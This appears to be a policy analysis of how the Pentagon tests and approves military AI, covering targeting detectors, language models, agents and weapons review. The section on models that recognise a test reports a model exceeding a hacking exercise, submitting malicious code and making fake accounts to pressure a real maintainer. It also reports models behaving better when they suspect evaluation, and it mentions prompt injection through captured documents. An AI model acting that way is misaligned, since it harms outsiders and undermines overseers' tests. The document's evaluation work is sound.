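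A faster pace also lets more mistakes through. If 2% of approved targets are wrong, a force makes about seven errors a day when it approves 342 targets and a hundred when it approves 5,000. Shereshevsky adds that correct decisions can increase destruction too. Armies have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the capacity to find and attack them all, and AI removes that limit. Testers can't determine from an operational test how much force is acceptable, but they can at least report expected errors per day as well as per decision.

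### When human review is a safeguard

Before counting human review of every output as a safeguard, an approving official needs evidence that reviewers stop enough of the system's errors at the pace the unit will work. Kane and Chaudhry recommend experiments that measure operators' scrutiny at operational tempo, repeated for new versions of the model. For a targeting system, the test cases should include known errors of the most harmful kinds, such as a civilian marked as a fighter, and the reviewers must not know which cases contain them.

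Reviewers also need information that the system didn't supply. If the detector and the analyst both rely on an old database that lists a clinic as a barracks, the analyst will probably confirm the mistake. Testers should include some cases that a reviewer can resolve only by consulting another source, and see whether reviewers have the time and access to do so. They should also watch what happens after a rejection, because an analyst who has to justify every rejection to an impatient commander, but never an approval, will soon reject less often.

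Even perfect review of every output does not help civilians the system failed to flag. The aircraft experiments couldn't measure this kind of error because participants could revise their answers only after receiving advice. An operational test can measure it if testers include scenes where the system wrongly flags no one and ask the team to count all the civilians present.

Suppose reviewers in such a test reject 95 of 100 wrong targets when each has six decisions an hour, but only 40 when each has sixty. Human review would then be a strong safeguard only at the slower pace. The official could approve the system for up to six decisions per reviewer per hour and require the software to hold any further targets in a queue. A commander who wanted more targets reviewed each hour would have to find more reviewers, or show in another test that the same people could safely work faster.

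## Testing language models and AI agents for military tasks

Testers can describe the vehicle detector's performance with a few figures because it does one job, but a language model at the same headquarters does many. An officer might ask it to summarise the night's detector reports, translate an intercepted message and draft a movement order. The Pentagon's manual on operational tests excludes generative AI, so it doesn't give testers a procedure to follow.

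### One model, many tasks

A language model's score for translation doesn't show how well it drafts orders. Even a single task rarely has only one right answer, and two good summaries of the same reports may have almost no sentences in common. A bad summary can leave out a report, put a convoy on the wrong road or describe a convoy that no report mentions. Invented facts are hard to catch because the model writes them as fluently as true ones.

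The model may also answer the same request differently each time, because it usually generates text partly at random. Suppose it gets 90% of answers right, averaged over five runs of every task. It might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth, in which case the staff could learn which tasks to keep for themselves. Or it might have a 90% chance of success on every task, in which case it would get all five runs right on only about 59% of tasks (0.9⁵), and nobody could predict the next failure. Testers can't tell these cases apart by running each task only once.

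The wording of a question also affects the answer. "Where is the enemy's armour?" encourages the model to name a place even if the reports mention no armour, while "Do the reports mention any armour?" makes it easy to answer no. If testers use only one carefully written question, their results may overstate how well the model answers a tired captain who words the question less carefully.

Hostile text is a further problem because a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same form. An enemy who expects analysts to feed captured documents into a model can include a line in them telling the model to ignore vehicles on the northern road. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that checks on an input's format don't show that its content is safe.

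### What benchmarks leave out

Vendors usually advertise a model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. CSIS argues that general benchmarks don't measure military judgement. Well-known ones such as Massive Multitask Language Understanding use static questions with clean data, whereas a commander has to make decisions with incomplete information while an enemy tries to deceive them. CSIS would test a model the way an army tests a junior staff officer, by checking whether it can interpret the commander's intent and cope with ambiguity.

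The argument is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is a count of papers. CSIS found that studies benchmarking language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, with only a small share on defence. That shows a shortage of military tests, but not that a model with high general scores will do badly at staff work. Testing that would require ranking the same models on general benchmarks and on staff work. CSIS's work on escalation is better support, since it found differences between models that a test of general knowledge wouldn't measure.

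Researchers have begun to fill the gap in 2026:

| Benchmark | What it tests | A limit on what it can show |
|---|---|---|
| *WARBENCH* (March) | 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945, nine models | A model may remember the real battle |
| *ARMOR 2025* (May) | 519 prompts on the law of war, rules of engagement and ethics, 21 commercial models | Answers to questions may not match conduct |
| *SALUTE* (September) | Multiple-choice and open questions on doctrine and news | A language model grades some of the answers |
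| *MA-Bench* (October) | Operational planning | A written plan never meets an enemy |

*WARBENCH* (2026) found that open-source models reasoned much worse when terrain was complex or one side was far stronger. It also warns that a model that scores well on a cloud server may fail on the small computers that units carry. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) counted refusals as well as wrong answers and reported "critical gaps". Both results are from spring 2026, before the newest models came out.

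In *SALUTE* (2026), a model adapted for defence beat two versions of the general model Qwen3-8B on all eight tasks. This suggests specialised training helps small models, but it provides little evidence about the much larger ones on the Pentagon's portal. *MA-Bench* (2026) has the most useful scoring method for a commander. Its graders give no credit for fluent prose, weight errors by severity and apply vetoes, so one grave mistake can fail an otherwise good plan.

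Public benchmarks can help a buyer shortlist models. But developers may train on the questions, deliberately or not, and no public benchmark contains the reports that a particular headquarters handles.

### Building an evaluation

Suppose the headquarters wants the model to summarise each six-hour shift of detector reports for the commander. Testers would begin with real reports, perhaps from 200 past shifts. They would include shifts when two reports contradict each other and quiet shifts when a good summary would be that nothing happened. They would also withhold the test set from the vendor.

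Two experienced intelligence officers then separately list the facts each summary must contain and the errors that would be dangerous. If they disagree about one shift in five, the task is unclear, and a score won't mean much until they work out why they disagree.

The model summarises every shift five times for each of three wordings of the request, which makes 3,000 summaries. Officers would need 500 hours to grade them at ten minutes each, so testers will want a second language model to do most of the grading. Richard and colleagues review research on such judges and find them fragile. A judge's verdict can change when someone rewords the grading instructions without changing their meaning. In one experiment, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judge's false-positive rate rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider model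 judges better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. The headquarters could have officers grade 300 random summaries, which would take 50 hours, and check how often the judge agrees with them. Officers should also read every summary in which the judge reports a dangerous error.

The fifteen summaries of each shift are not independent, so the test has 200 cases, not 3,000. Even if no shift produces an invented tank company, testers can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of shifts would. At four shifts a day, an invented company could still appear as often as about once every seventeen days.

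Next, an opposing team plants hidden instructions in the reports. A fixed list of known tricks is a weak test, because a real enemy will keep trying until something works. Testers learn more by giving skilled attackers several days and recording how long they take to succeed and what they make the model do.

Testers also need to know whether the model helps the staff. CSIS recommends "uplift studies", which compare how well people do the same task with and without AI. For example, some teams would prepare the commander's briefing with the model and some without it, and testers would check how accurately the commander understood the enemy's positions. The teams with the model might finish in half the time but pass on more errors, because nobody had opened the original reports.

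When a new version arrives, testers rerun the same shifts and compare the results one by one. The new version might correct twelve summaries that the old one got wrong but make errors in six that the old one got right. The score would rise by three percentage points, but the staff would have no reason to expect the six new failures. A rerun takes little more than computing time and about a week of grading, which fits within the Pentagon's 30-day limit.

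### Errors that build up over an agent's steps

An agent does more than write a summary. It might read the reports, look up which unit is responsible for a road, check the weather, request another drone flight and draft an order. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times:

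| Steps | 98% right at each step | 99.5% right at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% |

For a 95% chance of an error-free run over 20 steps, an agent must get each step right about 99.74% of the time. Real agents can do better than this calculation implies, because they sometimes correct their own mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and corrects half of its errors, it finishes 20 steps with no uncorrected errors about 82% of the time. Agents can also do worse, when an early mistake makes later ones more likely. Testers have to measure whole runs, because they can't reliably calculate the result from single steps.

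Testers have to examine how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. An agent may produce a sound order after querying a database it was not authorized to use, or after guessing a grid reference that happened to be right.

In their August 2026 paper, Richard and colleagues examined how far existing test methods can cope with agents in command and control, the work of directing forces. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them:

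| Testers assume that | An agent weakens this because |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each | It makes up new sequences of actions |
| They know the inputs beforehand | It chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected systems are fixed | It can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Small differences grow from step to step |
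| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes what it does |
| The objective stays the same | It reorders priorities as events develop |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents pass each other free text |
| A person can supervise | It may act faster than anyone can follow |

An example shows how the first assumption fails. An agent proposes moving a repair unit from one support area to another, and also moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who treats both as "reassign a unit" may approve the second move after testing only the first.

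An agent's memory is probably the hardest problem for an approving official. An agent might track enemy positions from one watch to the next and pass on its own guesses along with real sightings, with no way for the incoming officer to tell them apart. After a month, the agent may behave quite differently from the one that testers approved, although nobody has installed anything and no rule requires a retest.

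Teams of agents can also have faults that none of their members has. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output from each of two models less than 3% of the time when using it alone, but 43% of the time when using the two together. The attacker combined the models for that purpose, so the figure doesn't apply directly to a military staff system, but it is still a good reason to test the team as a whole.

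Much of the paper is inference from how agents work. Richard and colleagues ran no tests on a military agent, and they accept that classified programmes may already have answers. Their practical advice doesn't depend on all eight assumptions failing equally. They recommend that officials approve an agent for a narrow role, block the most dangerous actions with software-enforced rules, measure how much its behaviour varies between runs, and give test results an expiry date. Testers could also keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give it a sample of the live inputs, and compare its responses with those of the agent in service to see how far the latter has changed.

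The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for its Agent Network project. Ordinary tests could nominally meet that promise and still leave these gaps.

### Models that recognise a test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It referred to its human targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

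Researchers at the institute then recreated the situation with simulated tools, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces in its notes. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three runs out of 25. Five of the other models also often attacked in circumstances where they had said an attack would cause harm.

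A model could answer all 519 prompts in *ARMOR 2025* correctly and still break the rules in the middle of a long task, so a questionnaire is not enough to check whether an agent respects the law of war. The evidence for this gap between answers and behavior comes from cybersecurity exercises with some safeguards switched off. The size of the gap in military planning is unknown, but testers need to look for it there.

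The institute's October 2026 findings also concern whether a model behaves the same when it recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, a suspicion Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

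In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated. This presents the opposite difficulty, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it wouldn't do to real people, and the test may then exaggerate the danger. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence, since Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for simulated ones.

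An agent that recognises when it is being tested can greatly distort the results. Suppose it breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of test runs. Testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%, which is less than a third of the rate in service. Running more trials will make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

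Armed forces are especially exposed to this problem because they do so much of their testing in exercises, with invented countries and messages marked "exercise". Testers can reduce the clues that a task is a test by using real past work with the markings removed. For a task such as summarising, they can also slip old cases with known answers into an ordinary shift's work.

To be tested safely, an agent that can send orders or change a network needs an isolated copy of the real environment, with real people working in it. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (Cashman, Milner and colleagues, 2025) describes a National Guard exercise on about 1,500 virtual machines with more than 300 participants. The exercise tested an AI-related network sensor, not a language model. Unplanned network faults, which a scripted test could easily have left out, cut off some of the sensor's data.

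### The evaluation system the Pentagon sought

On 11 March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common way to test AI. The project is called MYSTIC DEPOT, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026). Companies had until 24 March to respond.

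The request has two parts. The first, an "evaluation harness", is software that runs on classified and unclassified networks, connects to any vendor's model, gives it tasks, scores the answers and reports the results. The second is a method for writing benchmarks specific to government work. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* says that these benchmarks must break a mission into measurable tasks, define the scoring and use open models to set a baseline. They must also be hard for vendors to game by tuning their models to the test.

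Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that the harness should compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. It should also simulate failing networks, automatically attack the models with hostile prompts and be vendor-neutral. Such a harness is close to what the shift-summary evaluation needs and would make reruns for new versions much cheaper.

The officials also wanted something with "broad applicability rather than single-program optimization". Broad applicability makes sense for the software, but the test tasks have to be specific. A contractor can build the harness without knowing which errors would mislead a brigade commander in wooded hills. Officers who do know have to write the reference answers, which takes them away from other duties. The teams of ordinary users also have to come from outside the harness. A request for proposals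 is only a first step, and in June Trump was still ordering officials to submit standard test methods.

### Relying on vendors' results

A buyer without a system of its own has to rely heavily on the vendor's tests. These are useful because a vendor can run far more trials than a headquarters, and some vendors publish findings that embarrass them, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But the vendor chooses the tasks, the settings and what to leave out, and it has never seen the brigade's reports.

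Even a detailed disclosure can omit something important. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, examined the published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had reported signs that awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without such an estimate, a buyer can't tell whether to discount the safety results slightly or almost entirely.

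In 2025 Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used public evaluation results to argue that four commercial models the Pentagon was buying would probably miss the usual defence thresholds for critical military support, according to the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Vendors have since replaced those models, so the judgement may no longer hold. Determining whether it applies to the current models requires testing them on military tasks against a stated threshold.

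The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon lead its own tests and continue them after purchase. To do that properly, its testers need more access than an ordinary customer gets. The UK institute could study Mythos 5 closely because it could read the model's full reasoning and switch off the filters that block hacking requests. The Pentagon should secure similar access in its contracts before it pays the vendor.

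### Who may change the model

A test result belongs to a particular configuration, and a model's name doesn't identify one. Mythos 5 with its hacking filters off is a different system from Mythos 5 with them on. Memorandum 11's rule that companies need approval for material changes catches some changes better than others:

| What changes | Who usually changes it | Does the rule catch it? |
|---|---|---|
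| The model's parameters | The vendor | Yes |
| Filters and standing instructions | The vendor, or the company that builds the model into a larger system | Only if someone regards the change as material |
| Tools and databases | Often the headquarters itself | Not if no company is involved |
| An agent's memory | The agent, as it works | Probably not |

A vendor may consider a new sentence in the model's standing instructions trivial, but it can change how the model treats uncertain reports. It is safer to require notice of every change and let the testers decide which ones matter. The headquarters also needs to log its own changes. Someone must tell the officers who use the model when it changes, or they will keep working around the old version's mistakes.

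The Pentagon and Anthropic have been in dispute over limits on the use of Claude, and such limits affect what testers need to check. A vendor can write them into a contract, which doesn't change the model's output. If it also builds them into filters or training, an update may cause the model to refuse a task it did the day before. Testers should therefore include lawful requests that a model might decline and count the refusals, as Johns and colleagues did.

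When the Pentagon moved its work to other vendors, an office with its own set of tasks and reference answers could test the replacement on them within days, while an office that had relied on Anthropic's figures had to start again with another company's figures.

An agency that controls versions can also refuse an update, but a model that never changes misses security fixes and falls behind newer ones. The headquarters could instead keep the old version in service for the week or so it takes to rerun its 200 shifts on the new one. The contract would have to require the vendor to keep both versions running.

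## Approvals before use: network security and weapons review

Rerunning 200 old shifts on a new model takes about a week, but getting permission to put that model on a military network can take more than a year. If the model becomes part of a weapon, senior officials and lawyers may also have to approve it. A commander can easily mistake any of these approvals for proof that the system works. Weapons reviewers have to look at test results, but network security officials may approve a model without seeing any measure of its accuracy.

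### What an authority to operate certifies

The Pentagon has long granted authorities to operate under the Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for the whole federal government. A programme office first rates how much damage outsiders could do by reading the system's data, altering it or cutting off access to it. That rating determines which security controls the system needs. There are often several hundred, such as encryption, password rules and logs of each user's activity. Engineers install the controls and describe how each one works. Assessors then scan the software for known weaknesses, inspect its settings and sometimes try to break in.

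The senior official who makes the decision, known as the authorising official, receives three main documents from the programme office: the security plan, the assessors' report, and a list of remaining weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can refuse, approve with conditions, or approve outright, usually for up to three years.

Kane and Chaudhry say a single authorisation takes 12 to 18 months. They also cite a mid-2026 survey in which no decision-maker reported a time under six months. This appears to be the survey described in Second Front Systems' *Policy says move faster* (2026), a sponsored article on Defense One's website. The research firm GovExec Intelligence surveyed 200 Pentagon decision-makers involved in authorisations, and the reported range was 12 to 18 months "or longer".

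Second Front commissioned the survey and sells a platform for speeding up authorisations, so it benefits if the process looks slow. The article doesn't explain how the firm chose its respondents, or whether they described their fastest case or a typical one. Other accounts give a wider range of times. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authority To Operate* archive page includes a 2020 report that the Air Force's procedure could take "weeks or months", and a 2025 report of "months or years" across the department. A year or more is probably a fair estimate for a new system going through the full process, but approval can take less time.

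Delay can also cause harm. Carroll's CSET study, *Outpaced*, quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that faulty software had caused civilian deaths while critical fixes were "sitting on the shelf" awaiting authorisation. The study also found that the first half of the authorisation process takes new commercial suppliers the most time, and that reformers have hardly addressed it. It recommends that agencies publish which officials can authorise what, and which controls they consider critical, so that a supplier can find an official with time to examine its product.

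### Faster routes to approval

Under continuous authorisation, the official approves a team's way of building, checking and monitoring software instead of one finished version. The team can then release updates without another signature, as long as automated tools keep showing that the controls work and staff are ready to respond to an attack. The vehicle detector's developers could then install a retrained model on the day it was ready. This is probably better for security than an inspection every three years, because the team can deal with weaknesses soon after they are discovered. But it also removes an occasion for someone outside the programme to ask how well the new model performs.

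Reciprocity means one organisation accepts another's approval. If the Army has authorised the detector, an Air Force official reads the Army's evidence and checks only what differs about the Air Force's network. Congress has written a presumption in favour of reciprocity into law, but in the Second Front Systems survey 44% of respondents called it largely "aspirational" and 9% thought it impossible. Matt Conner, the company's security chief and a former authorising official, summed up a common attitude as "If we didn't do it, I don't trust it".

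That attitude is understandable, because the official who signs has to answer for a breach and may get little credit for the months saved. But it also causes long delays. If each service spends a year on its own review, one after the other, the second gets the detector after two years.

Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, announced the Software Fast Track programme in April 2025. Under her plan, suppliers submit a list of their software's components and an outside assessor's evidence. AI tools review the material, and software that passes gets a provisional authority to operate. CSET would go further by letting officials skip the rest of the checklist once a system met the critical controls, and having AI agents attack the system continuously while it was in service. CSET would also make an approval from any authorising official valid across the department,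 except for systems such as nuclear command and control.

CSET warns that reviewers might trust the AI tools too much, and that a central store of every system's weaknesses would be a security risk. It therefore wants a trial on low-impact, unclassified systems before AI agents share assessment reports between organisations. It also rejects an earlier proposal by the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, to skip compliance checks before authorisation, because no financial penalty can undo a leak of sensitive data.

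### Secure but inaccurate

Suppose one copy of the vehicle detector finds 95 of 100 vehicles, and another, trained on badly labelled footage, finds five. Both run the same code on the same server, with the same user accounts, encryption and security patches. Assessors would get the same results from both, and the authorising official would have equally good reason to approve them. An accurate detector on an unpatched server could fail the assessment.

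Security and accuracy do overlap where an enemy is involved. A control that detects changes to the model's files can show that nobody has swapped the parameters since approval. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the 2026 defence act also orders a security framework for AI that covers poisoned training data and tampering. Such controls protect the model's existing accuracy but don't measure it.

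Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to make provisional security approval the default for AI models that change every few months, but to keep an independent capability test that nobody could relax. The case for faster security approval is persuasive. If an assessor spends a year on a model that the company replaces every four months, the approved model will be three versions old and may have security holes that newer versions fix.

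But the capability test barely exists, and Kane and Chaudhry themselves report that the Pentagon can't staff it. If the department speeds up security approval now and builds the test later, the main effect will be to get untested models to units sooner. Slow accreditation has at least given testers time to measure a model, whether or not they used that time. Congress has ordered a standard assessment framework for the Pentagon's AI models, but according to Basumallik and colleagues it isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems.

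A new Pentagon instruction on software partly fills the gap. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that since 8 September each part of the department has had to verify before deployment that an AI capability's performance benchmarks are sufficient, and to monitor them in use. This is close to a general capability check, but it isn't independent, because the organisation that wants the model also decides whether the benchmarks are good enough.

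Officials could apply the Kane and Chaudhry proposal safely by basing the speed of approval on how the model will be used. A headquarters could get its summarising model within weeks for routine paperwork, but connect it to targeting software only after outside testers had reported its error rates. The security official shouldn't judge those rates, because expertise in networks doesn't help anyone decide how many nonexistent tank companies a model can acceptably report. The commander needs both the security review and the error rates before relying on the model.

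### Which weapons need senior review

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The difference can be small. A missile is semi-autonomous if the operator picks out a particular formation of tanks and sends the missile to find it, but autonomous if it is sent to attack any tank of a certain model, because a model of tank is not a "specific target group".

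Suppose the army builds the vehicle detector into an armed drone that searches an area and attacks armoured vehicles by itself. Senior officials must approve the drone twice:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
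| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that commanders and operators can exercise it |
| Testing | There are plans for realistic tests | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Correction | No separate check | Engineers can reprogram the system quickly, and a monitoring regime is in place |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

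Unlike the senior review, the testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons and apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon. Testers must run realistic developmental and operational tests against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. The results must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as intended.

The directive calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but it sets no maximum error rate. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a missile over open ocean and a drone over a town need different limits. But three officials decide what is acceptable, usually without publishing the figure, so outsiders can't tell whether a review was demanding or lenient.

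Four kinds of weapon don't need senior review at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target only objects
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also only against objects
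- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends partly on how the army intends to use them. If the army says that an operator will always choose a drone's targets, the drone can avoid senior review even though its software could choose them. Commanders are not allowed to use it autonomously later without approval, but they may be tempted to if the enemy jams the radio link and the drone is useless without its autonomous mode.

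The vehicle detector needs no senior review when it is used on an analyst's screen. Even inside a weapon, software that only points out possible targets to an operator leaves the weapon semi-autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That makes sense for testing, because a wrong label can lead to a wrong strike whether the software sits in a drone or a headquarters. But it would work badly for senior review if every update to Maven had to wait for three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. The Pentagon could instead extend the directive's testing rules to targeting software and keep senior review for the weapons themselves.

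The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping such waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. The waiver clause applies only to the two approvals and their criteria, so the separate sections on testing and legal review still apply. But the Barrier Removal Board may be able to set the testing rules aside, because they too are only department policy.

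Outsiders don't know how many reviews there have been or how demanding they were. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo a review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. Either the exemptions cover nearly everything the Pentagon has built, or it conducts the reviews in secret.

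### Congress's reporting rule and the overdue revision

Congress has responded with reporting requirements. The 2024 defence act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, including any that received waivers. Section 1061 of the 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

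The notice can arrive after the weapon has gone into action, and the committees can't veto the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to send another notice if it extends a waiver beyond the estimated period, and they suggest requiring one. A larger gap is that section 1061 applies only to waivers. If a programme office decides that its drone is semi-autonomous, it doesn't need a waiver, so Congress gets no notice.

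Trump's Memorandum 11 ordered Hegseth to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and review it every year after that. By early December there was no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine, and the update's effect on testing is unknown. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, since it has to brief only Congress.

Senator Ruben Gallego worried in June that a rushed revision could weaken testing. In a letter to Hegseth, he asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The order requires none of these changes. A revision could equally tighten the rules, for example by stating how much testing a retrained model needs.

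Congress may write its own rules. The House's draft of the 2027 defence act gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and requires procedures to identify the commander or operator responsible for each use of force. The Senate committee's draft goes further, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would put the existing review into law, set testing criteria, require records of how a weapon selected its targets, and create a repository of failures and near misses. If the Senate draft becomes law, the Barrier Removal Board will no longer be able to waive the tests the draft covers. But Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft doesn't address the directive's own waiver process, so it's unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip the senior review.

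### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but they don't have to publish these legal reviews, and few have described a standing procedure. The United States has not joined, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. A Department of Defense directive requires a legal review whenever the military plans to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

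A reviewer asks whether a treaty bans this type of weapon, as the treaty on blinding lasers does, and whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering. If the armed drone carries an ordinary explosive charge, both questions are easy to answer. The reviewer also asks whether users can direct the weapon at a specific military target and limit its effects. For an ordinary bomb, that depends largely on how far from the aiming point it lands. The drone selects its own aiming point, so the reviewer needs to know what it will aim at.

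To answer this, the lawyer needs more than an overall accuracy score. The tests should show how often the drone attacks ambulances, buses and farm tractors in each kind of terrain and weather where the army plans to use it. They should also show what the drone does when it meets something unfamiliar, and whether an operator can call off an attack when the enemy is jamming the radio. Even 299 trials with ambulances and no mistaken attack, enough to show an error rate below 1%, may not reassure the lawyer. If the army expects its drones to encounter 2,000 ambulances during a campaign, there could still be nearly 20 mistaken attacks.

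The protocol sets no maximum. The reviewer can compare the drone with the weapons it would replace, or approve it only for certain circumstances, such as daylight attacks in areas that civilians have left. Such a restriction can make a mediocre detector lawful to use, provided someone checks that the civilians have left. Approval doesn't make every later attack lawful, so the commander must still judge each time whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

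Article 36 was written decades before anyone retrained a weapon's software every few months. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to re-examine an existing weapon if a modification alters its function, and to review later modifications to a weapon that has already passed. A strict reader could count every retraining as a modification because it changes the model's parameters, while a lenient one could say that the drone still has the same function, finding and attacking armoured vehicles.

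It is more useful to ask whether the change affects a fact on which the first review relied. The US directive has a similar test for senior review. A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" enough to fall outside the earlier approval. For the armed drone, the two tests might work like this:

| Change | New senior review? | What the lawyer needs to know |
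|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model on more footage of the same targets and terrain | Probably not | Whether error rates for protected vehicles have stayed the same |
| The army wants to use the drone in towns | Probably | How often it attacks civilian vehicles in traffic |
| Developers add mobile radars to its targets | Probably | Whether it confuses them with television vans |
| Developers replace the model with a different type | Probably | Nearly everything that the earlier tests had shown |

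Small updates can add up to a large change even if none of them seems substantial. Suppose each update changes the drone's decision on a random 2% of objects. After twelve updates, it may treat about a fifth of objects differently from the version that the lawyer approved. Testers should therefore compare each new version with both the approved version and the previous one. A drone that kept learning during missions would be even harder to review, since its behaviour could change without anyone deciding to modify it. The simplest legal condition would be to forbid such learning until testers could check its results.

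### The Geneva decision

States have also discussed common rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

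This gives diplomats a task and more time, but it doesn't oblige any state to test or restrict a weapon. The states haven't agreed on what the instrument will contain or whether it will be legally binding. They could still adopt it as a binding protocol at a later meeting, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can block it. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

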